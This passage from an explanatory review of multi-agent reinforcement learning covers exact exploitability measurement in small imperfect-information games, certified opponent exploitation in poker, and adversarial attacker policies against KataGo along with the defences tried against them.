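The largest of these games has 29 billion states, too many to store. The program instead describes each policy by the probabilities of a player's own sequences of actions, which takes about a thousandth of the space. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' lists of probabilities and the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs, the expected payoff is $x^\top A y$. For a fixed $x$, the program computes $A^\top x$, generating the entries of $A$ as it needs them, then finds the best $y$ in one backward pass. An evaluation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.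 The general-purpose code in OpenSpiel ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 GB.

Rudolph and colleagues used these calculations to compare seven training methods:

- Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) is based on fictitious play, and PSRO on double oracle.
- ESCHER is based on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard way to solve poker-like games by reducing regret separately at each information state.
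- R-NaD is the regularised self-play method behind the Stratego agent DeepNash.
- PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD) are general policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely.

The tuning had two stages. For each of the 35 pairs of game and method, the researchers drew 50 settings at random, mostly by multiplying default values by powers of two between 1/8 and 8. They trained every setting three times for 10 million steps, which made 5,250 runs. They then trained the five settings with the lowest average exploitability for each pair ten more times each, for another 1,750 runs. The second stage used new random seeds because the best results out of 50 settings were probably due partly to luck.

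The policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall, with similar scores. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Head-to-head matches gave a similar ranking.

The gaps between methods were large. On the exploitability scale used here, a perfect pair of policies scores 0, and a pair that loses every game to its best responses scores 1. Without draws, a score of 0.20 means that the worst-case opponent wins 60% of games, and 0.75 means that it wins 87.5%. In the four board games, the median PSRO setting scored 0.99 or 1, and only a tenth of settings scored below about 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the game. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their MMD code against earlier work, they measured an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex.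 Approximate figures can be too low, so this comparison is rough, but the exact measurements put the methods in the same order.

Training each of PSRO's best responses for longer didn't help. When the researchers raised the range of training lengths twentyfold, the best tenth of settings reached only 0.88 to 0.97. The total budget stayed the same, so training each policy for longer left time for fewer policies.

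PSRO found exact equilibria in Dark Hex on some runs, probably because the first player has a winning policy that needs no randomness. PSRO therefore doesn't have to build a mixture of many deterministic policies.

### The role of regularisation

MMD dampens the cycling of naive self-play with two penalties. At each information state, its update is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t),$$

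where $q(a)$ is the estimated payoff of action $a$. The second term keeps the policy near a reference policy $\rho$, and the third keeps it near the current policy. If $\rho$ chooses every action equally often, the second term has the same effect as an entropy bonus, a reward for playing unpredictably. PPO and PPG also have an entropy bonus and a limit on the size of each update.

In rock-paper-scissors, the strength of the bonus greatly affects how the learner plays. Suppose the opponent throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Paper then earns 0.1 a round on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.1. Without the third term, a learner with $\alpha = 0.01$ throws paper more than 99.9% of the time, so it loses almost every round if the opponent switches to scissors. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it throws paper 51% of the time, rock 31% and scissors 19%.

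In the five games, exploitability was lowest on average with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven widely used software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found PPO weak because they used coefficients suited to single-agent problems. But regularisation can't be the whole explanation, because R-NaD also uses it and usually did worse than PPO.

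The experiment has several limits. Four of the five games are closely related, and every method was still improving when training stopped at 10 million steps. The experiment used the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, not the dozens of later variants. Both implementations learn best responses with DQN, which estimates the value of each action, so the results don't show how well PSRO would do with PPO instead of DQN. The policy-gradient methods also started from an entropy setting that had already worked in similar games, while most other defaults came from general software examples.

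Rudolph and colleagues expected the game-theoretic methods to do worse, and they published every run and setting so that others could check the tuning. Their results are good evidence that agents can reach fairly low exploitability in short two-player zero-sum games without training against a population of opponents. The results don't show that policy gradients will outperform game-theoretic methods in other games or with longer training.

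### Exploiting a weak player within a budget

Exact measurement can also control a learner's risk during play. In a restricted response, the right level of trust in the opponent model, $p$, varies between opponents. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, let an agent adjust $p$ during a match while keeping its exploitability below a fixed budget, which was 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc.

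The agent starts with a near-equilibrium policy and repeats three steps at scheduled points in the match:

1. **Detection.** The agent groups similar situations and counts how often the opponent takes each action. It flags an action only when a confidence interval for its frequency lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
2. **Response.** The agent builds a cautious model of the opponent from the flagged actions and computes a restricted response to it. This version applies $p$ at every decision instead of once per hand.
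3. **Certification.** The agent computes an exact best response to the complete new policy. It plays the policy only if its exploitability is within the budget, and otherwise tries a smaller $p$.

Suppose equilibrium players call 30% of the time in some group of situations, and the interval for this opponent's calling rate runs from 45% to 60%. The agent flags the difference because 45% is more than 10 points above 30%. Its model then uses the smallest deviation that fits the data, 15 points. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones so that they stay valid however often the agent checks them.

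The guarantee comes from the third step. By the definition of exploitability, the agent's expected payoff in any hand is at most 0.15 chips below the value of the game. This holds even if the model is completely wrong, or if the opponent knows the agent's policy and changes its own every hand. The guarantee covers only the expected payoff, so an unlucky agent can still lose more. Li and Huang also take the value of the game from a close approximation to equilibrium, and any error in that value adds to the 0.15-chip limit.

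The agent first received a perfect model of each opponent, to show what trade-offs were available. Against a player who called far too often, a restricted response with $p = 0.5$ earned 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Against other opponents, the agent gained much less for the same risk. A full best response to the opponent with the mildest flaws was the most exploitable policy, at 3.01 chips per hand.

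In the main test, the agent had 800 hands to learn each opponent's habits. Li and Huang used 24 scripted opponents, with ten random seeds for each. Twelve opponents had one or two glaring errors, and the other twelve deviated slightly from equilibrium throughout the game. The table gives average gains per hand over the last 160 hands, relative to the value of the game.

| Method | Gain (chips) | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
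|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |
| Half equilibrium, half best response to the model | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Full method with a budget of 0.15 | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | Not certified |

The gate plays equilibrium and tests a suspected weakness in a tenth of hands. It switches to a full best response to its model only after these tests have clearly made money. It never switched against any of the twelve opponents with small deviations, and it lost money to three opponents because its tests cost more than they earned. The full method gained 6.2 times as much as the gate.

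With the same model and $p = 0.5$, the half-and-half mixture gained slightly more than the full method, but its exploitability reached 13.6 times the budget because it plays an unrestricted best response in half of all hands. Since the equilibrium half adds no exploitability, the best response alone must have an exploitability of at least 4.08. Against a model close to equilibrium, many actions are worth almost the same, so small differences push a best response to extremes, like a player who always throws paper because the opponent slightly favours rock. A restricted response avoids most of these extreme choices because it must also do well against an opponent free to depart from the model.

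Keeping $p$ fixed at 0.5 worked nearly as well as the full method. On a subset of six opponents, a fixed $p$ of 0.7 gained 0.235 with an exploitability of 0.248, while the full method with a budget of 0.30 gained 0.234 with an exploitability of 0.254. Adjusting $p$ therefore doesn't seem to offer a better trade-off in Leduc. Its advantage is that the designer can set the exploitability limit in advance instead of having to find a fixed $p$ that stays within it.

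Li and Huang also tested opponents designed to exploit the method. One played a best response to every policy the agent adopted. The agent's worst expected loss in any hand was 0.063 chips, equal to its certified limit at the time, while a version without a budget lost 1.79 per hand on average. Another opponent played weakly until the agent changed its play, then attacked. Against this opponent, the certified agent lost 0.009 chips per hand and the version without a budget lost 1.25. Across Leduc, Liar's Dice and a larger form of Leduc, the guarantee held in all 36,000 hands, within a small numerical tolerance. Because the guarantee follows from a definition, this result mainly shows that the code works.

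The certificate doesn't guarantee that the agent will find anything to exploit. In 800 hands, the agent saw only 40 to 155 actions in each group of situations, but it may need about 1,000 to confirm that an action's frequency is 28% rather than 10%. With intervals better suited to long matches, the agent changed its play against one of the twelve opponents with small deviations after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Two of those seven changes lost about 0.002 chips per hand, which was within the budget, so exploiting a detected habit isn't always profitable.

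### AlphaExploitem

An agent can also learn to exploit opponents without any certificate. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a poker agent that reads a record of all earlier hands against the same opponent. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, summarises each hand and then combines the summaries. The agent learned with PPO against a league of strong past copies of itself, a wider collection of older copies and, in Leduc, eight weak hand-written players. These included a "maniac" that raises 95% of the time and a "folder" that, when it can fold, does so about 95% of the time.

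The test used twelve more hand-written players that the agent had not faced in training. Murgoci and colleagues also ran the trained agent with the record of earlier hands hidden, to measure how much that record contributed. The table gives average winnings in Leduc in big blinds per hand. The last row is the average of their exact figures for each opponent.

| Policy | Training opponents | Held-out opponents |
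|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem, record hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response to each opponent | 1.53 | 1.92 |

AlphaExploitem won slightly more against the held-out players than against the training opponents, but the held-out players were also weaker. It earned 72% of the possible winnings against the training opponents and 60% against the held-out ones, so some of its skill failed to transfer. It still won more than twice as much as an equilibrium policy. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, it won 0.38 per hand against training opponents and 0.10 against held-out ones, while an equilibrium policy won 0.08 and 0.04.

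Murgoci and colleagues matched the agent against an equilibrium policy in Leduc to check that the agent hadn't become weak itself, and it nearly broke even. This result is weak evidence about its exploitability, since always throwing rock also breaks even against an equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors.

The held-out players never reacted to the agent, so the test didn't include an opponent that acts weak and then attacks. Without its budget, Li and Huang's agent lost heavily to such an opponent, but that was a different system. AlphaExploitem's winnings aren't directly comparable with theirs, because the opponents were different and much weaker.

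### Capture the flag with three hidden locations

In some games, the designer can list every hidden type but cannot find the worst opponent. Aggarwal and How tested four training objectives in a capture-the-flag game on a network of paths. Three Blue agents try to reach a flag at the left, right or middle of the map, and two Red agents defend it. Red knows where the flag is, while Blue finds out only when it gets near. Blue scores 1 for a capture and −1 if it runs out of time, so a difference of 0.2 in average payoff is a difference of 10 percentage points in capture rate.

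Blue expects the flag on the left 10% of the time, on the right 35% and in the middle 55%. The four objectives use this information in different ways:

- Nominal payoff maximises the average score at the expected frequencies.
- Full regret minimises the largest regret over all possible frequencies.
- Limited regret, which Aggarwal and How propose, minimises the largest expected regret over frequencies that keep the left flag at or below 15%.
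- Limited payoff maximises the lowest average score over those same frequencies.

Blue trained separately against three fixed Red teams. Each team was Red's side of an approximate equilibrium of a small game with seven scripted policies per side. One equilibrium was based on nominal payoff, one on full regret and one on limited regret. Each of the 24 experimental blocks had 12 training runs, one for each pairing of objective and Red team. All runs in a block began with the same network and random seed, so any difference in their results against the same Red team must come from the objective.

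With only three locations, it's easy to find the worst frequencies for a given policy. The table gives the average result for limited regret minus the result for each other objective, taking either the worst case or the average over the allowed frequencies. Limited regret is better where the difference is negative in the regret column or positive in the payoff columns. Bold marks differences whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

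| Red team | Compared with | Worst-case regret | Worst-case payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal payoff | Nominal payoff | **−0.183** | **+0.214** | +0.001 |
| Nominal payoff | Full regret | **−0.628** | **+0.660** | **+0.349** |
| Nominal payoff | Limited payoff | +0.013 | −0.030 | +0.041 |
| Full regret | Nominal payoff | **−0.146** | **+0.164** | −0.006 |
| Full regret | Full regret | −0.039 | +0.039 | +0.029 |
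| Full regret | Limited payoff | +0.033 | **−0.048** | +0.028 |
| Limited regret | Nominal payoff | **−0.155** | **+0.196** | +0.009 |
| Limited regret | Full regret | **−0.059** | **+0.066** | **+0.056** |
| Limited regret | Limited payoff | +0.005 | −0.008 | **+0.051** |

Limited regret raised the lowest capture rate by 8 to 11 percentage points over nominal payoff against all three Red teams. The advantage varied a lot between runs. Against the three teams, limited regret had the lower worst-case regret in 17, 14 and 13 of the 24 blocks. The average payoffs were almost equal, but they are averaged over all the allowed frequencies, so they don't measure how much payoff Blue loses by using limited regret when the flag appears exactly as often as Blue expects.

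Whether limited regret did better than full regret depended on the Red team. Against the first team, limited regret did better in all 24 blocks. In one block that Aggarwal and How describe in detail, the full-regret learner spent most of its training on the left flag, the location it should expect least often. Its worst-case regret was 1.15, compared with 0.33 for limited regret, 0.47 for limited payoff and about 0.78 for nominal payoff. Against the second team, limited and full regret did not differ clearly on any measure.

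Limited regret didn't consistently beat limited payoff. Its worst-case regret was slightly higher on average against every Red team, though none of these differences was clear. Limited payoff had a better worst-case payoff against the second team, and limited regret had a better average against the third. With 27 intervals in the table, one or two could exclude zero by chance, so these two results are weak evidence. Both objectives exclude distributions in which the left flag is common, and in this game that seems to have mattered more than whether the learner minimised regret or maximised payoff.

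The regrets aren't exact. Aggarwal and How compared each policy with the best one trained with any of the four objectives in the same block, so the true regrets may be higher. They also kept the Red teams fixed rather than training a new defence against the finished Blue policies. All runs used one map and started from a copy of the same scripted policy, which may have suited some objectives better than others.

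### Games too large to solve

A certificate is harder to produce in a large game because it requires an upper bound on the learner's losses, and a trained attacker's winnings give only a lower bound. Li and Huang call this the main obstacle to using their method in full-size poker.

Evidence about opponents also becomes sparser as the game grows. By Li and Huang's count, adding two card ranks to Leduc raises the number of information states from 288 to 780. In this larger game, their agent played twelve opponents with small flaws. It had confirmed no deviations after 800 hands, and after 5,000 hands it had confirmed deviations by four of the twelve. Its average gain over those 5,000 hands was 0.007 chips, while an exact best response would have earned 0.38.

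Computing time was less of a problem in these games. In the larger Leduc game, certifying a policy took 12 milliseconds and computing the restricted response took 35 seconds.

A ranking of training methods from games with millions of information states may also not hold in much larger games. Rudolph and colleagues also solved the four board games using tables with a separate entry for every information state. In the three games other than Dark Hex, 512 rounds of an improved form of CFR left an exploitability of about 0.001 or less, while fictitious play left at least 190 times as much. Yet ESCHER, the neural-network method based on CFR, did poorly in every game. The best method with exact tables therefore isn't necessarily the best basis for a neural-network method.

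Exact calculations in small games can still help researchers judge how far to trust a trained attacker in large ones. A researcher could train an attacker against policies from the five solvable games and compare its winnings with the true maximum. If it misses large weaknesses in those games, finding none in a game such as Go would give little reassurance.

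## Attackers trained against strong agents

In a game as large as Go, no program can compute the worst opponent, so researchers have to search for one. They freeze the agent under test, which they call the victim, and train an attacker against it by reinforcement learning. If $\pi$ is the victim's policy, $a$ is any attacker and $v$ is the value of the game, then

$$\varepsilon(\pi) \;\ge\; v - u(\pi, a),$$

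because the worst opponent does at least as much damage as $a$. The attacker's winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

When players take each colour in Go equally often, the value of the game is a 50% win rate. An attacker that wins 97% of its games therefore shows that the victim's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. An attacker that wins only 20% gives no useful lower bound, because a copy of the victim would win half its games. The low win rate could mean that the victim is robust or that the attacker was trained badly.

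### Approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues developed a general method for training such attackers, called approximate best response. It adapts AlphaZero, a DeepMind program in which a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while a tree search tries out continuations. On the victim's turns, the attacker's search queries the victim's policy. In games with hidden cards, the search also calculates how likely each hidden hand is, given how the victim plays, and samples from those hands.

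In seven small games where the exact best response can be computed, the method won between 95% and 99.9% of what that response would win against rough approximations of equilibrium play. It did much worse in a large poker game. Against a reproduction of Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit hold'em, it won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. An older search method designed for poker had won 4,020 against the original Slumbot when limited to checking or calling until the third betting round. Even if the reproduction differs somewhat from the original, the general method probably missed most of the program's weakness.

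The Go experiments show how much measured exploitability depends on the attacker's training. Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they learned to evaluate positions. The first won only 23% of games against the second but seemed less exploitable, because its attacker won about 20% of games and the second's attacker won about 40%. They then trained attackers in stages, starting with a victim that barely searched and gradually increasing its search. The attackers' win rate rose to around 90%. (A later paper on Go attacks reads the same chart as 90% without search and 65% with the victim's full search.) The victims hadn't changed, so the earlier win rates were lower because the attacks were weaker.

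### From simulated robots to KataGo

Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced attacks of this kind on neural-network agents in 2020, using simulated robots that had learned two-player contests by self-play. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports that the attackers trained for 3% as many steps as the victims. In a game where one robot had to block the other's path, an attacker learned to fall over and curl into a ball. This would fail against most opponents, but seeing it made the victim lose its balance. Further training against the finished attacker protected the victim from that attacker but made it play worse against normal opponents, and a new attacker trained against the updated victim still succeeded.

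These victims were weaker than people, so stronger agents might have been safe. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. They started with random weights of their own and learned only from their own moves. They trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against later versions and more search. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

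The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

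Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at 99% until one move before the capture. This cyclic attacker won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, when a move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

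The attacker is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a team member and novice, beat it convincingly. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, notes that the test was imperfect because the attacker modelled its human opponent as KataGo. Still, the results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

People can also carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a professional.

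The trained attacker did less well against superhuman programs it hadn't trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. In a 2023 discussion titled *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, the team pointed out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-rated human would rank among the world's best 250. The attacker loses to amateurs, so its few wins reveal a flaw in the programs, although they prove nothing about exploitability in the formal sense.

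### Defences against newly trained attackers

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined this defence in later versions of KataGo and tested two more. In one, a victim and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how the defended agents did against attackers trained to beat them. The last column gives the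 total compute used to train each attacker, including the compute for any earlier attackers it was developed from.

| Victim | Attacker | Attacker's win rate, by victim's visits | Attacker's compute as a share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
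| Nine-round victim | Cyclic, from the ninth round of attack training | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine-round victim | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. The attacker uses this to rescue a group that had seemed dead. Pelrine could reproduce the attack against KataGo at one visit, but *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of games, explains that the attack requires more precision against deeper search and is hard for people to learn.

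After Wu added positions from the two 2023 attacks to KataGo's training, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% against the December 2023 network to zero against the May 2024 network. The cyclic attacker's win rate against the same two networks fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker for 293 more GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor), after which it beat the May 2024 network. KataGo had used about 41,500 GPU-days by then.

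The nine-round victim played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. After each round it beat all the attackers it had met, given at least modest search, but it never became reliable against new ones. It also became weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the original, undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The separately trained attacker did badly against the victim at that level of search, so the defence did make some attacks harder. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited how many kinds of attack the victim could practise against.

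The transformer's figure of 467% includes the compute used to train the original cyclic attacker, from which the transformer's attacker was trained further. The original attacker had taken about four times as much compute to train as the transformer. The extra training against the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. Without any extra training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

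These results describe networks from 2022 to May 2024, and both the attacks and KataGo have since changed. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for a varied set of game situations in which an agent does badly, without training an attacker. This is much faster than training one and works with any kind of agent, but the situations it finds amount to an attack only if an opponent can bring them about.

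KataGo's training site announced on August 25, 2026 that self-play was switching to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than the earlier ones. Its updates through mid-September cover strength and speed but include no results against newly trained attackers. Tseng and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to assume the switch removed the weakness, but their transformer was much weaker than KataGo, and they didn't rule out that a deeper one would do better.

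### Training against a population

Self-play gives the learner one opponent at a time, and training against a more varied set might leave it with fewer weaknesses. Czempin and Gleave tested this by training a main agent against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The opponents trained against the frozen main agent, then the main agent trained against all of them, and the two phases kept alternating. Each agent trained for 25 million steps. Czempin and Gleave then trained new attackers against the finished agent for up to 50 million steps and measured its robustness by how many steps the attackers needed to outperform it.

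In laser tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat a self-play agent. They generally needed more when the agent had trained with a larger population of opponents, though the results were noisy. With 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as many steps as with self-play, and each increase in population size helped less than the one before.

The other game, Simple Push, has a defender who knows which of two landmarks is the target and an aggressor who has to work it out by watching. A population of two made the aggressor about as robust as a population of 16 did. Attackers had to train for at least as many steps as the victim had. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the population size needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and Simple Push has only a few.

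The gains in laser tag required training 80 opponents along with the main agent, which took about 2 billion steps, 81 times as many as self-play. The number of steps used to train the attacker less than doubled, so it fell from roughly 60% of the defender's total to 1.5%.

The comparison also depends on how long the attackers train. With enough training, they beat the population-trained agents on average, but their average results against self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps. The self-play agents therefore looked more robust by the end of the experiment, though Czempin and Gleave think attacker training may have been less stable against them. Some self-play agents were hard to attack from the start, so a comparison based on a single victim could easily have given a different result.

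### Wrong objective or poor approximation?

One explanation for these failures is that self-play optimises the wrong objective. It rewards a program for beating players like itself, and neither copy of KataGo gains by playing for a ring. The Go team reported that some multi-agent learning researchers consider it textbook knowledge that naive self-play produces exploitable policies. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs can beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, which looks like the rock-paper-scissors problem at a very high level of play.

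Another possible explanation is that self-play had the right objective but training did not achieve it. If training had produced a policy that is a best response to itself, an attacker could not exploit it. On this view, the network evaluates positions inaccurately when they were rare in training.

Wu has proposed a detailed explanation of such an error. A group of stones in Go survives only while it has liberties, which are empty points next to it. Wu thinks that KataGo's network counts liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties several times and judges a doomed group to be safe. When Wu edited positions to break the ring while leaving the inner group surrounded, the misjudgment disappeared.

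In a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu estimated that the faulty method works on more than 99.9% of data from natural games. Training therefore does little to push the network toward a harder method that handles rings. Wu was more than 70% confident that the combination of convolutional networks and scarce data was the main reason for the failure.

Later experiments support only part of this account. Training on a small number of ring positions protected KataGo against the known attack, which is consistent with Wu's explanation. But the transformer learned entirely from its own games and still had the weakness, so convolution can't be the only cause. A shortage of examples can't be the only cause either, because the nine-round victim played many thousands of games against cyclic attackers and still failed when the ring or the group inside it had an unfamiliar shape.

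A participant in the 2023 discussion argued that both explanations could be true. A network that can't recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner of the board, then forget this while learning to avoid them in another, so the attacker could keep moving between corners forever. Tseng and colleagues' victims, however, trained on data that included games from every earlier round, and they continued to beat the old attackers but failed to extend what they had learned to new variants.

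The evidence therefore favours poor approximation as the immediate cause, but the objective determines where the approximation is poor. The more often two copies of the program reach a mistake, the more self-play corrects it. An attacker will steer every game towards the same mistake, however rare it is in training. This difference wouldn't matter if the network made no mistakes. A more direct test would be to train an agent of KataGo's strength with PSRO or AlphaStar's league exploiters, then train new attackers against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO and DeepNash's method as possible routes to a robust Go program.

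### Cost of attack as a measure

Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Even if someone could compute a Go program's exact worst-case score, it might not be very useful. No current program can play perfectly, so a perfect opponent could probably beat all of them nearly every time, and their scores would be similar.

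Tseng and colleagues therefore propose measuring the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games while using no more compute per move than the victim. This measure can distinguish policies that have the same exploitability. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared a player who always folds with a rough approximation of equilibrium play. Their exact exploitabilities were 1 and 1.01, but the attacker took longer to learn to exploit the approximate equilibrium.

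A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the compute needed to beat the victim, because somebody may find an attack that needs less. The result also depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with the victim's weights can copy the victim and win half its games without any training. One that can only query the network can win half by repeating the victim's training, so reaching that win rate never takes more compute than the victim's own training did.

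The figure can change considerably depending on how compute is counted. The attacker that beat the May 2024 KataGo used 9% as much compute as its victim if we include the attacker's predecessors, but 0.7% if we count only its final training. The original attack on KataGo also has two published figures, 14% from Wang and colleagues and 10% from Tseng and colleagues, who used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The amount of search the victim does also matters. The separately trained attacker in the table was highly effective when the victim used 512 visits but nearly harmless at 4,096.

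The amount of training an attack needs is most informative when the defender can limit access to the agent. Czempin and Gleave point out that a company could restrict how often outsiders query its system, so even doubling the training steps an attack needs might stop attackers with few resources. This protection is weaker if an attack developed against one agent also works against others. The original cyclic attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days to train against an open-source program, but people who had seen its games could use the same strategy against other programs, including the closed-source FineArt, without any training compute.

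Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that doesn't depend on compute. An agent meets it if it never loses a game that a person of ordinary skill could have taken over at some point and reliably won. None of the defended Go agents came close to meeting it. Against the cyclic attacks on the May 2024 KataGo and the transformer, for example, an amateur could save the game by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captured the ring. Against the separately trained attacker of the nine-round victim, the amateur only had to avoid filling in their own last liberty.

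## Tests on opponents, teammates and people absent from training

Training an attacker to beat a frozen agent shows how badly that agent can lose. Most opponents haven't been trained to beat one particular agent, and teammates try to help it succeed. Held-out tests cover these more ordinary cases by measuring how the agent plays with and against programs and people that were absent from its training.

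### The Melting Pot protocol

In 2021, Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games with a standard procedure for such tests. As Villin and colleagues describe it, researchers may use the game however they like during training, including changing its rewards or showing the learner extra information, but a population of test players stays hidden. During testing, the learner's policy is fixed. The learner plays a series of scenarios in which copies of it fill some seats and players from the hidden population fill the rest. The score is the average reward of the learner's copies only.

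In one scenario, every player is a copy of the learner, which shows what would happen if everyone adopted its policy. For example, an agent that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma does well against cooperators but badly against itself.

Each scenario produces a score, and the ranking of agents can depend on how researchers combine the scores. In this invented example, three agents play with the same three test partners.

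| Agent | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Average | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 2 | 41 | 2 | 40 |
| R | 45 | 45 | 10 | 33 | 10 | 55 |
| Best response to each partner | 100 | 100 | 10 | | | |

P has the highest average, R the highest minimum and Q the smallest worst-case regret. The average depends on how many partners of each kind the test includes. With four partners like partner 2 instead of one, Q would have the highest average. The minimum here depends entirely on partner 3, with whom no agent can score more than 10. Regret corrects for that limit, but it is only as accurate as the best responses used to measure it.

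### Competitive games

The simplest held-out opponent picks its moves at random. In *Territory Paint Wars*, two agents that train together paint the squares they cross on a 10×10 grid, and whoever holds more squares after 250 steps wins. After 8,000 training games, one of the agents won 73.5% of its games against a random player. After 12,000 it won only 21.6%, although its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout. A random player would have won about half its games against the same opponent, so by then the agent was doing much worse than random play.

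This collapse comes from a single run. The remedy was to replace the training partner with the random player in 20% of games. Ten new runs trained this way won 77.1% of games on average, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. But the random player was now part of training, so this average doesn't show how the agents would do against a player they hadn't trained with.

Such a failure can also have causes other than narrow training opponents. Two further runs kept the games against the random player but each left out one other part of the training method. One lacked a standard technique for crediting early moves with later rewards, and the other didn't put its inputs on a common scale. They won 9.6% and 12.6% of their test games against the random player, despite having met it in a fifth of their training games. At one point the second had been winning at least 97% of its recent training games, so a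 high win rate in training doesn't rule out this failure any more than an even one does.

Other experiments support self-play. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents for a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of 13 cards wins. The agents were tested against three hand-written programs: one that plays at random, a greedy one that plays its weakest legal combination, and a stronger one, "Smart", that tries to keep useful combinations together. Each test put one agent at a table with three copies of the same program, so an agent no better than its opponents would win 25% of games.

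| Opponents in training | Wins against random | Wins against greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Current and past versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent trained only against Smart had the lowest win rate even against Smart, although with unlimited training it should have learned a best response. Patwa suggests that a predictable opponent shows the learner too few kinds of position, and that training against past versions is wasted on mistakes the learner can already punish.

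The amount of data may also explain part of the difference. Both training runs lasted 320,000 games, but the learner controlled all four seats in self-play and only one against Smart, so self-play gave it roughly four times as many decisions to learn from. Each row also comes from a single training run tested over 1,000 games, so the gap of about three points between the first two rows could easily be chance. With a second learning method, which estimates the value of each action, self-play again did best, but training on Smart alone came second.

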